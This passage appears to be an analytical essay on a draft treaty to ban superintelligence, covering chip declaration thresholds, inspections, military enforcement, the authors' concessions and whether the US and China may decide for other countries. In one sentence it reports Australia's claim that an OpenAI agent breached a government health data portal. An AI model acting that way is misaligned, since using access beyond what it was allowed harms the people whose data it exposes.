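Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a research team. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor their use. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations but two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A small hidden group is therefore not much use for training a prohibited model, unless the owner secretly links it to many others.

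Research is harder to monitor than chips. Inspectors would interview scientists and place auditors in organisations that seem likely to break the rules, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The paper estimates that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of many of them. A few people using ordinary computers to work on a completely different approach to AI might escape notice.

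Under the draft, a country that suspects cheating could ask for a surprise inspection, and the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Executive Council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centre. Each could still rely on its own intelligence agencies, which most other countries could not match.

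If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone close to building superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against these attacks. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. It could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

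### What the draft's authors concede

The draft needs both the United States and China to join. Its authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They expect most other countries to follow, some under pressure. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

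They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel agreed in September is close to such a hotline.

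The paper also concedes that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers, but argues that the current path is more dangerous because between one and ten people could end up in control of superintelligence. This may be true, but the argument compares the treaty with the worst result of having no treaty. Licensing laws for training powerful models would carry less danger of either kind, though they would be weaker against a secret project abroad. The paper suggests limiting the inspectors' powers and publishing what they do, but the Chinese government would apply those safeguards at home without facing voters.

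The draft also doesn't state an acceptable level of risk. Its authors call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't say whether 1% or one in a million would be low enough. They suggest that countries might lift the ban after researchers have had years of success in making AI safe and experts agree that the methods work. The American and Chinese governments would decide whether those conditions had been met.

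### Whether powerful states may decide for the rest

Supporters of a coalition led by the United States and China argue that nobody else can enforce a limit. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. A ban on superintelligence signed by every country except the United States and China would probably achieve just as little. The draft adds that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes.

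The same history also explains why other countries distrust such arrangements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other members from getting any. In 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, condemned this system as "nuclear apartheid". India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but a single exception to a ban on superintelligence could be fatal. A limit is therefore more dangerous, as well as less fair, if the governments excluded from the arrangement resent it.

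Governments outside the two leading powers have asked for a larger role in AI. At the Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as China, called for rules centred on the United Nations. The ministers at Seoul, including those from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, promised to encourage developing countries to take part in "inclusive governance approaches".

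The governments of poorer countries want access to AI at least as much as protection from it. Jones's model suggests that poorer people have more to gain from extra income and might reasonably accept more risk for it. Giving their countries a vote could therefore raise the acceptable level of risk.

Yet the two powers also have a reason to accept too much risk. They have about 21% of the world's people. If they received 63% of the benefits of superintelligence and counted only their own citizens, they would break even at three times the risk that the world would. A world limit of 1% would become nearly 3%. This increase is smaller than the sixfold one for the United States alone in the earlier example, because the two powers together would count more of the possible deaths, but they would still ignore almost four-fifths of them.

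AI incidents already affect countries outside the coalition. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The US–China channel would not require either country to warn Australia about future incidents.

### Forbidding a risk and permitting one

A government usually needs less authority to refuse a risk than to impose one. If the United States and China stopped their own companies from building superintelligence, Kenyans might lose cures those companies would have discovered. Under the all-affected principle, they would deserve a hearing. But neither government has a duty to give Kenyans new technology comparable to its duty not to kill them, so the two governments could reasonably stop their companies without Kenya's permission.

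The draft goes well beyond that, because it would also stop Kenya from building superintelligence and deny it large groups of chips if it refused to join. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, which a country can exercise without its neighbours' approval. However, the article of the UN Charter it cites refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. The argument also depends on how likely the danger is. Bombing a data centre might be justified if the model being trained there had a 10% chance of killing everyone, but not if the chance were one in a trillion. The two powers would have to judge this themselves, and one of them might want to get rid of a competitor.

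Lifting the ban would expose everyone to the remaining risk, so it needs the widest consent. Yet the draft lets the American and Chinese governments amend the treaty by agreement, while other members may only make recommendations. A better rule would let the two governments tighten the limit quickly but require broad support from all members to raise it.

Support for raising the limit would be hard to measure fairly. If 150 countries joined the treaty and three-quarters had to agree, the 38 smallest could block a change, even with well under 1% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population instead would give China and India enormous influence. The European Union combines the two methods by requiring most laws to have the support of 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population. A treaty could use a similar test, although some governments would be voting on behalf of people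 who had never elected them.
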